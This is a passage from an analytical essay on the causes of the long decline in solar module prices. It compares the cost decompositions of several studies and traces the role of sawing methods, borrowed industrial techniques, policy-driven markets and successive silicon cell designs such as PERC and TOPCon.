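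### Nemet's earlier answer

The economist Gregory Nemet had already analyzed the same decline in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (2005), an early version of his article *Beyond the learning curve* (2006). He attributed 43 percent of the price decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to efficiency and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. None of his other four factors contributed more than about 3 percent. For the same years, Kavlak and colleagues put the contribution of larger factories at only 8 percent.

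Putting Nemet's choices into their calculation one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

- Kavlak and colleagues measure a factory by the number of modules it makes, and Nemet by the watts. Using watts raises the share of plant size from 8 to 14 percent.
- Nemet's typical factory made 125 kilowatts of modules a year in 1980, and theirs made a megawatt. Starting from the smaller factory raises the share to 25 percent.
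- Nemet applies economies of scale to the whole cost of a module, including its materials, though with a weaker exponent of 0.18. This brings the share to 42 percent, almost exactly his result.

Kavlak and colleagues have the better argument on the first point, because a factory measured in watts seems to grow when its modules become more efficient, even if it makes the same number of panels. They are probably right on the third as well, because a large factory may get a discount on glass but needs about as much of it per module as a small one.

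The second point is a factual disagreement, and the evidence on it is less clear. One of their two sources for 1980 gives one megawatt as the world average plant capacity, but the other describes it as the capacity of a *large* plant. If Nemet's figure is right, plant size accounts for about 19 percent of the decline in the first period under their own method.

The two studies also disagree about silicon use. Nemet's figure for 1980 is 28 grams per watt, whereas the figures of Kavlak and colleagues imply about 86, mainly because they rely on a 1977 article that reported that about 80 percent of purified silicon became scrap. For 2001 the two are close, at 18 and 16 grams. The higher starting point leaves much more room for silicon use to fall, which is a large part of why silicon price and usage together explain 33 percent of the cost decline in Kavlak and colleagues' study and 15 percent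 in Nemet's. Nemet left out other materials because he considered them far too cheap to matter, so savings on glass and frames are counted under other factors in his model, such as plant size.

If Nemet's findings were all correct, two factors would explain nearly three quarters of the decline. That would weaken the claim that the savings were evenly spread, but it would not mean the decline was a series of S-curves from successive technologies, because a larger factory making the same kind of panel is not a new technology.

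Nemet's work also covers the years from 1975 to 1979, which Kavlak and colleagues leave out. The price fell by about two thirds in those years, and the seven factors in his model explain less than half of the drop, probably because the customers changed. In 1974 satellites accounted for 96 percent of the market, and their panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as panels for use on the ground. By 1979 ground-based uses had 64 percent of the market. Nemet calculates that this shift alone lowered the average price by $22 per watt, which is most of the drop his model had failed to explain. By that estimate, nearly one of the ten halvings in price since 1975 came from selling a different mix of panels.

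Some of the early price drop reflects lower quality. Satellite panels had to work for 20 years without maintenance, while ground-based modules of the mid-1970s lasted between six months and two years. Later declines in price per watt understate the improvement, because panels began to last longer and the measure doesn't account for lifespan. One leading manufacturer lengthened its warranty from 5 years to 10 in 1987, 20 in 1993 and 25 in 1999.

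A third study, by Unni Pillai in 2015, covers 2005 to 2012. It gives efficiency about the same weight as Kavlak and colleagues do but gives more to the price and usage of silicon, and it finds no statistically significant effect of plant size after controlling for other factors. The dates explain at least part of the difference over silicon, because polysilicon was already scarce and expensive in 2005. The disagreement about plant size is harder to explain away and is another reason to treat the 36 percent as a rough figure.

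### From 2012 to 2025

Kavlak and colleagues also used their equation to project how far the cost could fall if factories became ten times larger than in 2012, nothing went to scrap, and every other variable improved by 25 percent. In this scenario, their most favourable, the cost falls to 44 percent of its 2012 level. By the end of 2025, the actual price, adjusted for inflation, was about 6 percent of the 2012 cost. If the true cost was a quarter higher than the price, it was about 8 percent of the 2012 cost. Efficiency had risen by about 55 percent, which on its own would have cut the cost only to about 65 percent of its 2012 level.

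ITRPV divides the decline since 2010 into two parts. Efficiency learning, which means getting more watts from the same area, saved about 8 percent per doubling of cumulative shipments. Per-piece learning, which means making the module itself cheaper, saved 10.5 percent. Because the price per watt is a module's price divided by its watts, the two rates should compound to about 18 percent per doubling (1 − 0.92 × 0.895). However, ITRPV fits a learning rate of 40.8 percent to prices since 2006.

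The different starting years do not explain the mismatch. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2005-2015* gives an American average of $1.59 per watt for 2011, when the world had installed about 67 gigawatts. By the end of 2025, cumulative shipments had reached 3,178 gigawatts, about 5.6 doublings, and the price was 9 cents per watt. The price therefore fell 40 percent per doubling, and correcting for inflation would make the fall steeper. At 18 percent per doubling, a watt would still have cost about 54 cents.

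The efficiency rate seems right. At 8 percent per doubling, the 23.5 percent efficiency of today's modules implies about 14.8 percent in 2011, which fits the 15.2 percent that Kavlak and colleagues give for 2012. The problem must therefore be the per-piece rate, which would have to be about 36 percent to match the price record. Modules have also grown from 1.64 to about 2 square metres, so the price per panel has fallen less than the price per square metre, but accounting for this only lowers the required rate to about 33 percent.

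The most likely explanation is that ITRPV splits the saving by subtraction when it should divide. Efficiency alone would have lowered the price from $1.59 to about $1.00, a saving of 59 cents. The whole saving was $1.50, which leaves 91 cents for cheaper modules. Subtracting 91 cents from $1.59 gives a "per-piece" price of 68 cents, a decline of only 14 percent per doubling. With division, the price at unchanged efficiency would be about 14 cents per watt today instead of 9, and the decline from $1.59 would be 35 percent per doubling.

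Subtraction would also explain ITRPV's puzzling statement that per-piece learning has slowed since 2019 and is now stabilising. ITRPV attributes the slowdown to larger modules and higher costs, which did matter for a few years. But the price per watt fell by about half in 2023 and by another third in 2024, while efficiency improved far less. A drop from 12 cents to 8 cuts the price by a third, but a 4-cent change would barely show on a curve that is still near 70 cents.

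With a per-piece rate of 36 percent, efficiency gains account for about a sixth of the proportional decline in recent years, and cheaper modules account for the rest. Modules are cheaper partly because they are being sold below cost. But if the true cost at the end of 2025 was 25 percent above the price, the per-piece rate since 2011 would still be about 32 percent, so most of the saving came from making panels more cheaply.

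## The inventions behind the savings and the markets that paid for them

A cost equation can show that thinner wafers saved money, but not how engineers made the wafers thinner. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 inventions since 1970 that changed the variables in such an equation. About half affected modules, and the others affected the rest of a home solar installation, such as its mounting, permit or inverter (the device that converts the panels' current for household use).

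### The list of 81 innovations

To find innovations, Kavlak and colleagues started from the module cost equation, extended to cover a whole installation. For each variable, they searched papers and technical reports for changes that had affected it, and in 2018 they asked a few industry experts what the search had missed. They counted a new idea, or an old one put to a new use, if someone had made it work commercially and it changed at least one variable. Their table has another 49 entries for other causes, such as bulk discounts, wages and practice on the production line.

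Kavlak and colleagues sorted the innovations into ten types, and one innovation could belong to several. Those for modules were mostly better materials, new tools and new manufacturing processes, often in combination. The "architectural change" type covered only the layout of the whole installation, so no change inside the module could qualify. The lack of architectural changes among the module innovations is therefore not evidence that the module never went through a paradigm switch.

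They dated each innovation by following citations in papers and patents back to the industry that first sold or widely used it. The module innovations span the whole period but are most common in the 1970s and 1980s. Costs kept falling steeply for decades afterwards, so a good part of the later savings probably came from refining these inventions and using them on a larger scale. The early cluster may be partly an illusion, though, because people have had longer to recognize which older inventions mattered.

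Kavlak and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive and that the number of entries does not measure their impact. The count also depends on how one groups improvements. Czochralski growth, the pulling of ingots from molten silicon, is one entry, although it took many separate improvements. The list of 81 is therefore weak evidence that the savings came in small pieces. Estimates for single inventions would test this better, and Kavlak and colleagues worked one out for the wire saw.

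### From blades to wires

Around 1980, manufacturers cut wafers one at a time with inner-diameter saws, which they had taken over from the chip industry. The blade is a thin steel ring with diamond grit on its inner edge. Multi-wire saws replaced these saws from the early to mid-1980s, according to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* (Gambhir, Gross and Green, 2014). Stoneworkers in nineteenth-century Europe had already cut slabs with wire (*Wafer Slicing Using a Modern Slurry Wiresaw and Other Saws*).

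In a multi-wire saw, a single steel wire winds many times around grooved rollers to form a web of parallel strands. The machine pushes blocks of silicon through the web and cuts thousands of wafers at once. The wire carries a slurry, a liquid full of hard silicon carbide grains about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The grains do nearly all the cutting, chipping away the silicon as they roll between it and the wire.

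Kavlak and colleagues estimate that the switch to wire saws reduced silicon use by 44 percent and raised a factory's output by 30 percent. Putting these changes into the cost equation for 1980 lowers the cost of a module from about $29 to $24 per watt, with 88 percent of the saving coming from reduced silicon use. The $5 saving is nearly a fifth of all the dollars saved per watt between 1980 and 2012. But it is only about 0.3 of a halving, and the cost halved 4.7 times over those years, so the wire saw accounts for about 6 percent of the decline on a log scale.

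The dollar figure is also on the high side. It attributes $4.66 per watt of silicon savings to wire saws, whereas the 2018 study by the same group attributes only $4.02 to all reductions in silicon use up to 2012. The newer estimate assumes that the full benefit came all at once, when silicon was at its most expensive. With the 2018 method, which spreads each change over the period, the saw's contribution comes to about $2.40, or a little over 8 percent of the total. In practice the benefit came gradually, because early wire saws cut thin wafers slowly and broke more of them, and their wire and slurry cost more than the old saw's supplies until the mid-1990s. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out savings from the thinner wafers that wire saws later made possible.

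By about 2010 slurry saws were close to their limits. *Diamond wire-sawn silicon wafers* (Bidiville, Wasmer and colleagues) reports that a cut took almost half a day and turned about half the silicon into waste. The most promising alternative was to fix diamond grit to the wire, so the grit would scratch the silicon away directly. *Diamond wire sawing* (Coustier, Penot and colleagues, 2012) calls the first tests, which used wire from the sapphire industry, a disaster. Diamonds covered the whole surface of that wire, so silicon dust quickly clogged it, and the wire stopped cutting and broke. Wire for solar wafers now has diamonds on less than a tenth of its surface, which leaves room for the dust to escape.

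Diamond wire cut at least twice as fast as slurry, but in 2012 it cost over a hundred times as much per kilometre as plain steel wire. It was competitive only because a single-crystal wafer needed about one metre of it, instead of about 100 metres of steel wire. Factories also no longer had to prepare and recycle slurry, and could expect diamond wire to get cheaper as more manufacturers made it.

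*Surface characteristics and damage distributions of diamond wire sawn wafers* (Sopori, Devayajanam and Basnyat, 2016) describes a typical saw. Its wire is 50 to 100 kilometres long, with a steel core about a tenth of a millimetre thick and a layer of nickel or resin that holds the diamonds. The saw runs the wire forward, then back by a slightly shorter distance, so that a little fresh wire enters with each cycle. Water-based fluid washes out the dust. At the reported speeds, cutting through a standard block takes about two to six and a half hours.

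The Swiss firm Meyer Burger pioneered the diamond saws, and the Chinese wafer maker LONGi says it was the first to use them widely, according to pv magazine (2018). Chinese equipment makers then made the saws cheaper. In pv magazine's *CEO interview*, LONGi's head said that diamond wire had reached 60 percent of single-crystal wafer production by the end of 2014. Makers of multicrystalline wafers, which are cut from blocks of many small crystals, were slower to switch. The mixed crystals and impurities make these wafers harder to cut. Diamond wire also leaves a different surface, so cell makers needed new chemical treatments to roughen the wafers and reduce reflection. The industry as a whole switched in 2017, according to InfoLink's *Quest for thinner wafers and wires ramp up tungsten diamond wire application*.

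Most of the improvement came after the switch from slurry to diamond wire. The diamond wire of about 2016 made the kerf, the width of silicon lost in each cut, only a sixth smaller than slurry did, according to TaiyangNews' *Diamonds Are A Wafer's Friend*. The industry roadmap of the time projected that the kerf would fall to 85 micrometres within ten years, but by 2025 it had fallen to 49, according to the latest ITRPV edition.

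| Saw | Wafer thickness, micrometres | Kerf, micrometres | Wafers per centimetre of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurry wire, 2012 | 180 | about 160 | 29 |
| Diamond wire, about 2016 | 180 | 125 | 33 |
| Diamond wire, 2025 | about 130 | 49 | 56 |
| Diamond wire, forecast for 2036 | 114–119 | 36 | about 65 |

High silicon prices sped this up. Polysilicon prices rose sharply in 2021, and InfoLink reports that manufacturers responded with thinner wafers and wires. Average silicon use was 4.8 grams per watt in 2016, according to PV Tech's *Lower silicon consumption due to wafer innovations to hit polysilicon demand* (2017). It is now about 1.6 to 1.8 grams, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Expects TOPCon To Lead As BC And Tandem Technologies Expand*, partly because cells have become more efficient.

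These improvements in sawing are large, but they account for a small part of the price decline. Silicon made up 14 cents of the $1.08 that a watt cost in 2012, so nearly halving the silicon in each wafer would have saved about 7 cents, or a tenth of a halving in price. Adding the earlier switch from blades brings the total from forty years of better sawing to roughly 0.4 of a halving. The true figure could easily be twice as high, because sawing also got faster and silicon was expensive in 2021, but sawing would still explain less than a tenth of the whole decline.

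Ribbon methods avoid sawing altogether by drawing a thin sheet of silicon straight from the melt, so they waste none in cutting. Despite this clear advantage in principle, they lost to steady refinement of the older sawing process. Gambhir and colleagues report that ribbon cells had almost 6 percent of the market in 2001 but that production ended in 2013. ITRPV forecasts that methods without sawing will have less than 1 percent of the market even in 2036.

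### Methods from other industries

Like diamond wire, screen printing came to solar from another industry, in this case the manufacture of electronic circuits. It puts the metal contacts on a cell by pressing silver paste through a patterned mesh, and a furnace then hardens the paste. Printing was faster than depositing metal in a vacuum and needed cheaper equipment. But most of the pastes on sale in the 1970s and 1980s did not suit silicon, so the solar industry had to develop its own. Printed contacts also made cells somewhat less efficient than more precise methods did, but manufacturers accepted the loss because printing was so much cheaper.

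Czochralski growth came from the chip industry, where growers had learned to control the crystal's width with optical sensors. Solar manufacturers now refill the crucible between crystals to get several ingots from it. For many years multicrystalline wafers outsold Czochralski ones because they were cheaper to make, and they had about two thirds of the market in 2017. But diamond wire suited single crystals better, and LONGi cut costs further by building very large factories. Bernreuter Research's *Daqo's wafer biz exit shows* cites a forecast that the multicrystalline share would fall to 5 percent by 2022, and ITRPV found only Czochralski wafers on the market in 2025. This doesn't fit the stacking story well, since the older of the two methods won.

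The chip industry also supplied the furnaces that spread additives into the wafer and a process for coating the wafer from a gas. Anti-reflective glass coatings already existed for optical equipment, but the solar industry had to make them last for decades outdoors. Kavlak and colleagues' full list of 81 innovations includes others that began in metallurgy, electronics and the oil industry. The solar industry did at least some of the work of adapting most of the 81.

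The solar industry long depended on other industries for its raw material. Until the mid-2000s, solar firms mainly used silicon that had failed the chip industry's purity standards (Kavlak et al., 2018). Chipmakers used more than 80 percent of all polysilicon before 2000, but by 2012 solar firms were using about 90 percent.

Kavlak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that at most 23 percent of the savings came from outside the solar industry. They reached this figure by adding up the savings from three variables: silicon price, wafer area and factory cost at a given size. The figure is not really an upper bound, although they describe it as a rough one, because it leaves out silicon usage. They cite wire sawing as an improvement from other industries, and its main effect was on silicon usage. Including silicon usage would raise the total to about 38 percent, and some efficiency gains also relied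 on equipment from chip factories. But these figures give other industries full credit for inventions that solar engineers had to rework, so the true share could be higher or lower than 23 percent.

The fall in solar prices therefore depended partly on methods borrowed from other industries. A product with fewer related industries to borrow from might have stopped improving much earlier. The borrowed methods changed how factories made silicon cells, but the cells kept working on the same principle. Some of the benefits also went the other way. The chip industry began moving from inner-diameter blades to wire saws, according to PVEducation, an online textbook.

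### Research, scale and practice

The 2018 study traces each variable in the cost equation to a second level of causes, because an invention's origin does not show what kind of effort produced the savings. Research and development (R&D) covers improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Economies of scale are savings from larger factories and bulk purchases. Learning-by-doing covers only small improvements from repeating routine production, so it is narrower than the "learning" in "learning rate".

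Kavlak and colleagues assigned efficiency, wafer area and silicon usage entirely to R&D, plant size to scale, and yield to learning-by-doing. They split the savings on other materials equally between R&D and scale. They classed the fall in silicon prices before 2001 as "other", since it was largely a by-product of the chip industry, and assigned the later fall to scale because polysilicon producers had built much larger plants. Changes in factory cost at a given size also went under "other". Applying these rules to the savings in each period gives the following shares:

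| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The rules for assigning savings are judgements, and the results depend heavily on them. Kavlak and colleagues tried assigning all savings on other materials to scale and half of the savings from wafer area and silicon usage to learning-by-doing. That lowers R&D's share for the whole period to about 35 percent and raises the share of learning-by-doing to 20 percent. Assigning all savings on other materials to R&D instead raises R&D's share to about 70 percent. All these versions count efficiency gains purely as R&D. Gambhir and colleagues think much of the work of getting efficient laboratory cells into mass production was learning-by-doing, so even a 20 percent share for learning-by-doing may be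 too low.

Statistical studies have not settled the question either. Gambhir and colleagues review several, including one of module prices from 1976 to 1994. It found a learning rate of 9 percent when it held economies of scale constant and 28 percent when it allowed them to vary. Across the studies they review, the estimated saving from doubling the size of a factory ranges from zero to about 12 percent. The effects are hard to separate because factories, research budgets and total output all grew together. Assigning whole variables by engineering judgement avoids this problem, but the results then depend on the quality of that judgement.

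Kavlak and colleagues also estimate how much of the decline came from policies that created a market, such as subsidies for buyers. They count all the savings from scale and learning-by-doing, and half of those from R&D, assuming that private firms paid for half of it. This gives about 60 percent. Leaving out the private R&D lowers the estimate to a little under a third.

The R&D assumption is doubtful for the early years. Gambhir and colleagues cite an estimate that governments paid for 80 percent of solar research in the early 1980s and less than 10 percent in 2008. If private firms paid for only a fifth of the research that mattered, the policy share would be about 41 percent. The calculation also attributes every larger factory to policy, although some customers would have bought panels without a subsidy. It seems safe to call market-creating policy a major cause, but 60 percent is probably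 near the top of the plausible range. Governments also paid for most of the remaining R&D.

### Who paid

The first important customer was the American space programme, which could pay almost any price for power in orbit. Gambhir and colleagues report that the US government spent about $50 million on space cells in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the research led to purer crystals, better ways of adding boron and phosphorus, and metal grids on the front of the cell. On the ground, panels first made economic sense far from the grid, for example on navigation lights and radio relays.

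After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government funded solar panels for ordinary use. From 1975 to 1985 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, ran the Flat-Plate Solar Array project, which combined research with five rounds of government purchases. The purchases totalled only about 500 kilowatts of panels, which today's industry ships in less than half a minute. The project paid firms such as the Optical Coating Laboratory to compare saws for slicing ingots, and it tested each new generation of modules outdoors. During the project, cell efficiency rose from about 5 to 10 percent and production costs fell more than fivefold. The glass and plastic layers still used in modules replaced silicone rubber.

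Gambhir and colleagues argue that the project produced a dominant design, a version of the product that most firms adopt and then compete to make cheaply. Their argument fits the cluster of module innovations in the 1970s and 1980s. It also gives some support to the stacked S-curves view, because these years look more like the start of a new product than the later decades do. But by Gambhir and colleagues' figures, production costs fell another tenfold between 1985 and 2012 with the same basic module.

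Japan and Germany then created mass markets. In 1997 Japan began a programme that paid half the cost of home solar systems and reduced the subsidy as prices fell. Germany guaranteed solar owners a price for the electricity they fed into the grid. At first this was 90 percent of the retail price, which attracted few buyers. The market grew quickly only with much higher rates and a programme for 100,000 roofs around 1999. Similar tariffs in Spain caused a boom and then a bust. Governments were now spending far more on subsidising installations than on research. One estimate that Gambhir and colleagues cite puts German support for solar research at about 3 percent of its support for installations, and the Chinese figure at about 1 percent.

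Much of the production for these markets moved to China from the mid-2000s. A study of early 2012, which Gambhir and colleagues summarise, put the cost of a Chinese module at just under 75 cents per watt and an American one at just under a dollar. About 22 cents of the gap came from larger factories and their discounts on materials and equipment. The largest Chinese plants were approaching two gigawatts a year, while a typical American one made about half a gigawatt. China later supported demand at home too. Its "Top Runner" programme favoured high-efficiency modules, which helped the makers of single-crystal wafers, though Bernreuter Research's *A look inside the monocrystalline boom on the solar market* attributes only part of their growth to the programme.

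The effort behind each step grew throughout. With a learning rate of 26 percent, each doubling of cumulative production requires twice as many modules at 74 percent of the price, so buyers spend 48 percent more on it than on the doubling before (2 × 0.74 = 1.48). At that rate, the 23rd doubling costs more than 5,000 times as much as the first. Only part of this money went into improving the product. Gambhir and colleagues cite interviews with solar firms which suggest that market growth between 2004 and 2010 raised research spending but lowered it as a share of sales. Even so, small improvements continued partly because more and more people had money to look for them. If the industry had stayed the size it was in 1985, silicon modules would have had the same physical potential, but their price would probably have stopped falling long ago.

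## Changes of cell design within silicon

Since about 2018, manufacturers have twice replaced the standard silicon cell with a new design. Over the same years, they also changed the type of crystal and the additive used in the wafer. These changes are the best evidence that silicon modules were a series of technologies, because each time the old version lost most of its market within a few years.

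### How a silicon cell loses energy

When light knocks an electron loose in silicon, the electron leaves behind a vacancy called a hole. The cell delivers power only if the electron reaches a metal contact before it drops into a hole. This drop, called recombination, turns the electron's energy into heat. It happens most easily where the crystal's regular pattern breaks down: at impurities, at boundaries between crystals, at the surfaces, and especially where metal touches silicon. *Status and perspectives of crystalline-silicon photovoltaics in research and industry* (Ballif, Haug and colleagues, 2022) reports that two iron atoms per hundred billion atoms of silicon can cut a cell's efficiency from 20 percent to about 12.

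Cells also lose light because the metal lines on the front shade 3 to 4 percent of the surface, and the surface reflects about another 3 percent of the light. Resistance in the lines and connections wastes some power. The physics of silicon causes other losses, which keep even a perfect cell of this kind below about 30 percent efficiency.

Recombination in different places adds up:

1/τ = 1/τ_bulk + S_front/W + S_rear/W

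Here τ is the average time a loose electron survives in the cell, τ_bulk is the time it would survive if recombination happened only in the interior, and W is the thickness of the wafer. Each S measures how quickly recombination happens at one surface. Suppose the rear surface accounts for 8 units of loss and the interior for 2. A purer crystal that halves the interior loss cuts the total loss by a tenth, from 10 to 9. If a better design first cuts the rear loss to 1, the same crystal cuts the total by a third, from 3 to 2. Reducing one loss makes it more worthwhile to reduce the next, which helps explain the order in which manufacturers adopted new designs and wafers.

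### Five designs

The aluminium back-surface-field cell, or Al-BSF, dates from 1972. Manufacturers print aluminium paste over the whole back of the wafer and heat it to about 800 °C. The aluminium melts and dissolves some of the silicon, which recrystallises on cooling with aluminium atoms in it. This layer creates an electric field that pushes electrons away from the back. The method is cheap because one step makes both the field and the contact. But metal covers the entire back, and recombination there limits these cells to just over 20 percent efficiency.

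PERC, short for passivated emitter and rear cell, reduces that loss with an insulating film between the wafer and the aluminium. A laser opens small gaps in the film so that the aluminium touches the wafer only there. The film also reflects unused light back into the wafer. Martin Green, Andrew Blakers and their colleagues at the University of New South Wales published the design in 1989, according to *PERC Solar Technology*, a page from QEPrize, the engineering prize that honoured the work. A laboratory version reached 25 percent efficiency in 1999, but it relied on expensive patterning methods from the chip industry. Equipment makers, manufacturers and research institutes took until 2010 to bring a cheaper version to market.

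Once PERC was cheap enough, it spread quickly. Liu and colleagues put its market share at 50 percent in 2019, against 40 percent for Al-BSF. *Historical market projections and the future of silicon solar cells*, by Vicari Stefani, Kim and colleagues, reports a share of more than 80 percent by 2021. By 2025 PERC's share had fallen to about 14 percent.

PERC's successor, TOPCon (tunnel oxide passivated contact), keeps the rear metal off the wafer altogether. The back of the wafer has a film of silicon oxide little more than a nanometre thick, with a layer of polysilicon on top, and the metal touches only the polysilicon. The oxide repairs defects at the wafer's surface but is thin enough for electrons to pass through. Researchers suggested contacts with a thin insulating layer in 1972, and by 1983 others had proposed replacing the metal next to that layer with silicon. The Fraunhofer Institute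 for Solar Energy Systems in Germany presented the modern version in 2013. Factories adopted it in the late 2010s, and it overtook PERC in 2024.

Heterojunction cells have a coating of amorphous silicon, which lacks a regular crystal structure, on both sides of the wafer. The coating forms the junction and protects the surface extremely well. The Japanese firm Sanyo developed the design around 1990, and cells have been on sale since 1997. In 2015 the industry roadmap forecast a 15 percent market share by 2023, but the actual share was below 5 percent, according to pv magazine Australia's *Predicting the solar future* (2024). The main obstacle was probably cost. Amorphous silicon loses its protective effect at high temperatures, so these cells need different equipment and silver pastes. In 2022 the equipment for a gigawatt of yearly output cost about 360 million yuan, compared with 190 million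 for TOPCon and 150 million for PERC. Heterojunction modules on sale were no more efficient than TOPCon modules, so buyers had little reason to pay more for them.

A back-contact cell has all its metal on the rear, so nothing shades the front. Researchers at Purdue University proposed the design in the mid-1970s for use in concentrated sunlight. Swanson (2008) recalls that SunPower introduced a 20 percent efficient cell of this type in 2003, when ordinary modules converted perhaps 13 or 14 percent of sunlight. SunPower's *Manufacture of solar cells with 21 percent efficiency* describes its first production line, in the Philippines, which could make 25 megawatts a year. The cells remained a premium product for small roofs and similar uses, because the most efficient modules could cost two to three times as much as ordinary ones. Manufacturers now have cheaper versions, and ITRPV forecasts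 that back-contact cells will reach up to 28 percent of the market within ten years. Some forecasts in TaiyangNews' *Projected Market Shares Of Different Solar Cell Technologies* approach 40 percent by 2030.

| Design | Origin | On the market | Market share | Module efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-BSF | 1972 | from the mid-1970s | dominant until about 2018 | about 18.5% at best |
| PERC | 1989, Australia | from 2010 | over 80% in 2021, about 14% in 2025 | 21.7% |
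| TOPCon | 2013, Germany (precursors from 1972) | from the late 2010s | largest since 2024 | 23.5% |
| Heterojunction | around 1990, Japan | from 1997 | below 5% in 2023 | 23.5% |
| Back contact | mid-1970s, United States | from about 2004 | up to 28% forecast for 2036 | 24.1% |

The module efficiencies come from ITRPV, except the Al-BSF figure. That figure is an estimate for a 20 percent efficient cell in a modern module, which loses about 7 percent of the cell's efficiency to gaps between cells and other factors.

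### New crystals and an old kind of doping

The move from multicrystalline to single-crystal wafers was due partly to cheaper sawing and partly to the change in cell design. An Al-BSF cell lost so many electrons at the back that a better crystal raised its efficiency less than it could have. PERC removed much of that loss, so crystal quality mattered more. In 2020 a single-crystal wafer still cost 30 to 35 cents and a multicrystalline one 13 to 18, yet single crystals had about 80 percent of the market, because their higher efficiency lowered the other costs per watt.

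PERC's rear film also released extra hydrogen into the wafer, which repaired some defects but caused a new kind of degradation in warm sunlight. In early tests, cells lost up to 16 percent of their efficiency. Multicrystalline wafers were affected most. Single crystals also degraded under light, because boron and oxygen in them formed defects, but by then engineers had found ways to deactivate those defects. Roadmap forecasts for multicrystalline wafers' share of the 2022 market ranged from 10 to 45 percent, but Vicari Stefani and colleagues put the actual share at about 3 percent.

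Replacing boron with gallium avoided the boron–oxygen defects altogether. The industry switched almost as soon as patents on the use of gallium expired in 2020. Gallium's share of p-type wafers (those with boron or gallium as the additive) rose from about 10 percent in 2019 to over 95 percent in 2021. This replacement was even faster than PERC's, but hardly anyone would call it a new paradigm, because the rest of the cell stayed the same. The speed of a replacement is therefore a poor guide to how fundamental the change is.

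With TOPCon, manufacturers then switched to n-type wafers, which contain phosphorus instead of boron. These wafers tolerate metal impurities better and avoid the boron–oxygen problem, but cost about 6 percent more at the same thickness. Their share was about 5 percent until 2018, 17 percent in 2022 and about 82 percent by 2025. Roadmaps from around 2023 had projected that n-type cells would become the mainstream product only between 2026 and 2029.

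N-type silicon was also an old idea. The earliest silicon cells used it, but satellite makers preferred p-type wafers because they withstood radiation better, and makers of ground panels followed them. Like single crystals, n-type wafers became worthwhile after other parts of the cell had improved, so they fit the stacking account just as poorly.

### What carried over

Vicari Stefani and colleagues compare the production steps for each design. Their chart shows eight main steps for an Al-BSF cell, from roughening the surface to printing and firing the contacts. PERC keeps all eight and adds two. TOPCon has twelve, about nine of which have a counterpart in PERC. A heterojunction cell also takes eight steps, but only about half match those for Al-BSF. PERC and TOPCon, which let manufacturers keep using most of what they knew, were the two designs that took over the market.

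Manufacturers replaced much of their equipment when cell designs changed. Many built new PERC lines, with faster tools and cleaner rooms, and shut down their Al-BSF lines rather than upgrade them. They could afford this because equipment had become so cheap. Ballif and colleagues report that the cost of equipping a PERC cell factory with a yearly output of 10 gigawatts fell within six years from at least $1.2 billion to $280 million. Spread over six years of production, the lower figure is about half a cent per watt.

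Established panel makers often adopted the new cell designs themselves. JinkoSolar and Trina Solar were already among the largest when they moved to TOPCon, and by the second quarter of 2023 n-type modules made up 58 percent of JinkoSolar's shipments. By the standard of Christensen's disk drive study, this makes TOPCon look more like a new component than a new architecture.

Customers could also treat the designs as versions of one product. Silicon modules go through the same set of roughly 50 stress tests, whichever cell design they use. By the end of 2025, ITRPV found almost no difference in price per watt between PERC and TOPCon modules.

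### Small S-curves in efficiency

The case for nested S-curves is much stronger for efficiency than for price. PV Tech's *Why TBC will follow shortly after TOPCon* says PERC cells reached their limit of 23.5 percent in 2023, and TOPCon overtook them the next year. Vicari Stefani and colleagues put the practical limit slightly higher, at about 24 percent, but agreed that the industry would need another design to keep raising cell efficiency by half a percentage point a year.

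Module efficiency also improved faster once cell designs began to change. It grew by about 2 percent a year in relative terms during the Al-BSF era, from 1980 to 2012, and has grown by about 3.4 percent a year since. Without new designs, growth would almost certainly have slowed.

Some of the recent efficiency gain came from the module's layout, though. Ballif and colleagues calculate that the same PERC cells, with an efficiency of 22.4 percent, would give a 19.5 percent efficient module in a typical 2017 layout and a 21 percent efficient one in a 2021 layout. The newer layout uses larger wafers, cuts them into strips and leaves less empty space between them. The relative gain of nearly 8 percent is almost as large as the gain from replacing PERC with TOPCon.

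The new designs were also slow to reach wide use, which fits poorly with the view that trends depend on successors arriving in time. PERC reached the market 21 years after it was first published and took almost another decade to become the leading design. Back-contact cells have been on sale for more than 20 years without doing so. By the time Al-BSF neared its limit, several better cells already existed, and the industry mainly lacked cheap ways to make them. Much of the progress therefore consisted of small improvements to lasers, coatings and pastes that made existing designs affordable to produce.

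### Prices during the changeovers

The price record shows no clear break when PERC replaced Al-BSF. Prices departed from the long-run trend in 2016 and 2018, but ITRPV attributes this to market fluctuations, and in 2016 the switch had barely begun. In 2021, when PERC had more than 80 percent of the market, module prices rose because polysilicon became two to three times more expensive and glass was scarce.

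The switch from PERC to TOPCon coincided with the steep price fall of 2023 and 2024, but TOPCon's higher efficiency explains little of it. If a panel cost the same to make, the higher efficiency would lower the price per watt by only about 8 percent, and PERC modules ended up just as cheap. The switch may have contributed indirectly, since manufacturers were building TOPCon lines while many PERC lines were still running, which probably worsened the glut.

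If neither PERC nor TOPCon had succeeded, and today's modules had Al-BSF cells with an efficiency of 18.5 percent, they would cost about 11.4 cents per watt instead of 9 at the current price per square metre. That difference is about a third of one halving, and the price per watt has halved roughly ten times since the mid-1970s.

This estimate leaves out some indirect benefits. New designs gave manufacturers a reason to install faster equipment, and efficient panels save on land, mounting and wiring, which raises demand for them. These benefits may also have lowered the cost of panels per square metre. Even if the true effect were three times the estimate, the new designs would explain only about a tenth of the total decline.

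### One technology or several

Experts on solar cells describe this history both as continuous improvement and as a series of distinct designs. ACAP's *Silicon PV at a crossroads*, a summary of a paper by Green and colleagues from the Australian Centre for Advanced Photovoltaics and several manufacturers, presents five major cell architectures. PV Tech's *Solar's ascendancy* calls silicon's development "a story of continuous improvement" and then divides it into eras by cell design. Ballif and colleagues use the phrase "paradigm shift", but they apply it to the larger wafers and new assembly methods of 2019.

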